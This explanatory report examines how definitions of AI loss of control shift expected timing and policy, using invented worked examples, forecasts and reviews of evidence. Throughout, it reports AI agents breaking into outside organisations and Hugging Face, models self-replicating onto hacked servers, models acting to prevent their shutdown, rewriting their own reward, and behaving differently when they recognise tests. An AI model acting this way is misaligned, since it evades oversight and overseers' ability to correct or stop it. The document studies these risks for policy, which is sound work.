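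The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI for information about the break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so a case could fit the definition of loss of control in the EU code that supports the Act and still fall outside the Act itself.

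## How does the threshold change the expected timing?

If loss of control is defined to include any sufficiently capable system, rather than only superintelligent ones, the first event can come earlier but never later. Every event that counts under the narrow definition also counts under the wide one, because a superintelligence that escapes human control must have been capable enough to escape.

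This holds whatever you think about AI, as long as the two definitions differ only in the intelligence they require, but real definitions often differ in other ways too. Stix and colleagues note that the definitions in the EU code and the January 2025 International AI Safety Report imply different timelines, although neither names a level of intelligence. Events that fit the code's definition arguably happen already, but they thought it implausible that any system on the market in late 2025 would fit the report's. Requiring a more lasting loss of control can therefore delay the expected date by itself.

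The logic also leaves open how far apart the two dates are. It could be a week or thirty years.

### A worked example

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much the choice of definition can matter. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody has built a sufficiently capable system by a given year. That is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has built a superintelligence, plus a 30 per cent chance that there are only sufficiently capable systems that are not superintelligent. Suppose also that people lose control in 30 per cent of the cases with a superintelligence and 5 per cent of the cases without one.

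1. The chance of losing control with a superintelligence is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 per cent.
2. The chance of losing control without one is 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 per cent.
3. The narrow definition covers only the 3 per cent. The wide definition covers both, or 4.5 per cent.

The narrow definition leaves out a third of the risk. The true share could be higher, because in some of the cases that involve a superintelligence, people might already have lost control to an earlier, weaker system.

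The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If people lost control in 20 per cent of the cases without a superintelligence, the total risk would be 9 per cent and the narrow definition would leave out two-thirds of it. Someone who believes that only a superintelligence can escape is in effect claiming that the figure is zero, in which case the two definitions would give the same answer.

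To turn the risks into dates, suppose the year in the example is six years away and the chances build up as follows.

| Years from now | Sufficiently capable, not superintelligent | Superintelligent | Risk, narrow definition | Risk, wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

A government that decides to act when the risk reaches 1 per cent would act in two years under the wide definition and in a little over four years under the narrow one, although the world would be the same in both cases.

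### What can present systems do?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded in the International AI Safety Report that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. When models misbehaved in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

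The finding about long tasks is the most outdated. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The test uses a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

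The models started on a machine with no login details, and AISI told them only to take over the Windows systems of the company's research department. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An agent that lost track of its work or gave up at unexpected obstacles couldn't have done this. But staying free might take months of open-ended activity, which is much more than two days of work towards one clear goal.

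The test also favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and no human or AI team was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. A system trying to stay out of human control would have to evade such a team.

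However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its tests showed. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget or better supporting software might improve the results.

Later work has also partly superseded the finding about replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) showed several models breaking into a vulnerable server and copying over everything needed to run themselves. The copies then did the same to new targets. An agent that can steal computing power doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent it. But the test used deliberately vulnerable machines, and making a copy is easier than keeping it running once the server's owner has noticed.

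By September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, had studied the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the February report, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

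The February report's main conclusion may still be right under its definition of losing control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI stopped its agents once it noticed them, and AISI's models had no human opponents. We still know little about how current systems would fare against people determined to remove them.

### How good is the evidence?

Experiments on AI misbehaviour vary widely in quality. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. It excludes passive loss of control and concentrates on systems that seek power. Most of the properties resemble the capabilities in the February report, but they also include reward hacking, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation, as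 in the agent that ignored the coin.

Uuk and colleagues judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a test of deception shouldn't just measure memory. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the test.

Three of the researchers independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. If any rating was insufficient, they called the study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "needing caution", they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the evidence was for or against it. If most were reasonable, they could call it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". They then combined the studies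 of each property and checked how stricter or more generous scoring would change the verdicts.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
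| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

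The assessments add up to 25 because some studies cover more than one property. Uuk and colleagues describe the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability, so it cannot replace the invented 5 per cent in the worked example.

The self-preservation studies show why the verdicts are cautious. In one, 16 leading models faced an imminent shutdown, and many acted to prevent it. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that a model could keep pursuing its goal only by taking a harmful action. A model that did so might have been trying to survive, or just solving the problem it was given.

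The reward-hacking evidence has a different weakness. Researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward without being trained to. Further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. But it happened less than 1 per cent of the time, and few developers would train a model that way on purpose.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues used AI models to suggest flaws in the studies, and although the models assigned no scores, the human raters weren't strictly prevented from seeing their suggestions. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. Despite this selection, no study provided strong evidence for any of the properties.

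A bigger problem with using the verdicts to judge timing is that the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The "speculative" verdict on replication rests on two conflicting studies, neither of which showed the complete process that researchers demonstrated in May 2026. The verdict against situational awareness looks dated too, since Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. July's Singapore Consensus called behaviour that undermines control a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and an early warning of loss of control.

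Uuk and colleagues would reply that a model may recognise a test only because it saw the questions in training. This matters for judging whether the model understands its own situation, but less for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test for any reason can behave differently during it.

Stronger evidence may not arrive in time. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically. For example, nobody should release a model on the open internet to find out whether it can be removed. A government that waits for that kind of evidence before acting may have to wait for a real escape.

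### When might each threshold be crossed?

Few forecasters try to predict when AI will be "sufficiently capable" of escaping, perhaps because the answer depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. The philosopher Leonard Dung comes close, arguing, in Uuk and colleagues' summary, that it is feasible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. That date is an outer limit and doesn't imply how intelligent such systems would be.

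Most forecasts are about automated AI research, human-level AI or superintelligence, and small changes in wording can move the date by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. They asked others when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and those answers gave an even chance only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two questions should have had similar answers.

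*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives much earlier dates. In it, AI can do the work of the best human AI researchers by August 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. They presented this as one plausible course of events, and by the end of 2025 their revised model gave later dates.

| Milestone | How the forecasters define it | Date | Source |
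|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Does the best human AI researcher's job, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | August 2027, in one scenario | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Human-level AI, by task | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by 2047 | Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 |
| Human-level AI, by occupation | Can fully automate every occupation | Even chance by 2116 | Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 |
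| Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027, in one scenario | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Superintelligence | Smarter than the smartest humans | Possibly the 2020s or 2030s | Barnett and Scher, 2025 |

These dates don't form a single timeline. A machine that beats human workers at every task is already more than human-level in the usual sense, yet the surveyed researchers' date for it is 20 years later than Kokotajlo and colleagues' date for superintelligence. That gap comes from differences between the forecasters rather than the milestones. All these forecasts also predate the tests and incidents of 2026.

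Another approach is to extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A 40-hour working week is 80 times as long, which takes a little over six doublings. Agents would reach week-long tasks in late 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or in early 2028 if each took four. But the trend comes mostly from well-defined technical tasks, and nobody knows what length of task an agent would have to be able to complete in order to escape.

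Even the people who design a test can misjudge when AI will pass it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on each of its first 12 attempts. One bad forecast doesn't mean every forecast is too slow, but AISI knew this test better than anyone and was forecasting only months ahead.

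### Months apart or years apart

The time between sufficiently capable systems and superintelligence depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 plausibly could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up the research.

Suppose the two thresholds are five years of ordinary research apart. If automation makes all the research ten times faster, the gap shrinks to six months. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If a fifth of the five years is waiting that AI can't shorten, that part still takes a year. The other four years of work take about five months, so the gap is about 17 months. Even a much cleverer AI couldn't bring the gap below a year without more chips or a way to need fewer experiments.

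Better AI then speeds up the research that leads to the next improvement, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one is harder to find than the last. Suppose superintelligence is five doublings of software efficiency away and the first doubling takes six months. All five take just under a year if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, but more than six and a half years if each takes 50% longer than the one before.

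Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate which effect would be stronger in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They gave about a 60 per cent chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. These judgements rest on a simple model and little data, but they make a gap of months a serious possibility.

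If the gap is short, the choice between the two definitions hardly affects the estimated risk. Suppose, in the worked example, that rapid automation means 35 points of the 40 per cent chance involve a superintelligence and only 5 don't. The risk is then 10.5 per cent under the narrow definition and 10.75 per cent under the wide one. Both are more than double the original 4.5 per cent, and people have less time to prepare.

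If the gap lasts for years, the narrow definition leaves out a long period in which many companies may run systems that are capable enough. That period would also give people time to learn from failures they could still correct.

Outsiders might not see a short gap between the two thresholds. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell. The Singapore Consensus adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that even the developers' own staff may therefore struggle to understand how the oversight works. A regulator that tests only products on the market could still be looking for the first threshold when a company's internal system passes the second.

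### When should precautions begin?

A precaution has to start early enough to be ready when people need it. Suppose a new law takes three years to pass and put into effect, and a government expects sufficiently capable systems in four years and superintelligence in nine. The government should start on the law next year if it is worried about sufficiently capable systems, but it can wait six years if it is worried only about superintelligence. If it waits and automated research then shortens the gap to six months, superintelligence will arrive in four and a half years, before the government has started on the law.

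This makes it risky to wait for superintelligence before acting, even for someone who thinks that only a superintelligence can escape human control permanently. They still need an earlier sign that it is coming, such as progress in automating AI research.

Stix and colleagues suggest preparing for a "state of vulnerability", which society reaches when AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough capability, resources and permission to cause a loss of control if something later goes wrong. They want governments to have emergency plans that are easy to put into action by then, along with rules about where companies may deploy AI. Since the state of vulnerability depends partly on permissions, a country could reach it years before another that uses the same models more carefully.

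Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and that keeping AI out of critical services means giving up some of its benefits. Uuk and colleagues add that regulators who overestimate the risk may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. If regulators underestimate it, safeguards may fall behind what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence the "evidence dilemma".

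The cost of a precaution determines whether the choice of threshold matters. Suppose losing control would do £100 billion of damage, and an emergency programme would prevent one loss in ten. At the original risk of 4.5 per cent, the programme is worth 0.045 × 0.1 × £100 billion, or £450 million. At the narrow definition's 3 per cent, it is worth £300 million. The definition therefore changes the decision only for programmes costing between £300 million and £450 million. If the loss could be permanent and worldwide, £100 billion would be far too low, and many more programmes would be worthwhile under both definitions.

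Measures that produce evidence and take few resources, such as incident reporting and independent testing, can therefore begin before anyone settles the argument about superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues recommend both as a response to weak evidence, although they warn that people might be unable to detect or recover from the most severe kind of escape. Emergency plans take more resources, but they are useful only if somebody has written and rehearsed them beforehand. A ban on building certain systems has large enough downsides that its supporters need a much better idea of where the danger begins.

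Governments are considering triggers based on capability. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted a call in September 2026 for an international institution that could convene countries "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would need to know promptly that somebody had crossed one. AISI's hardest test went from unsolved to solved the first time AISI used it on these models, so no intermediate score gave warning. Engadget reports that after the result, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A government that ties its duties to a capability threshold would have to repeat its tests at least as often as such analyses go out of date.
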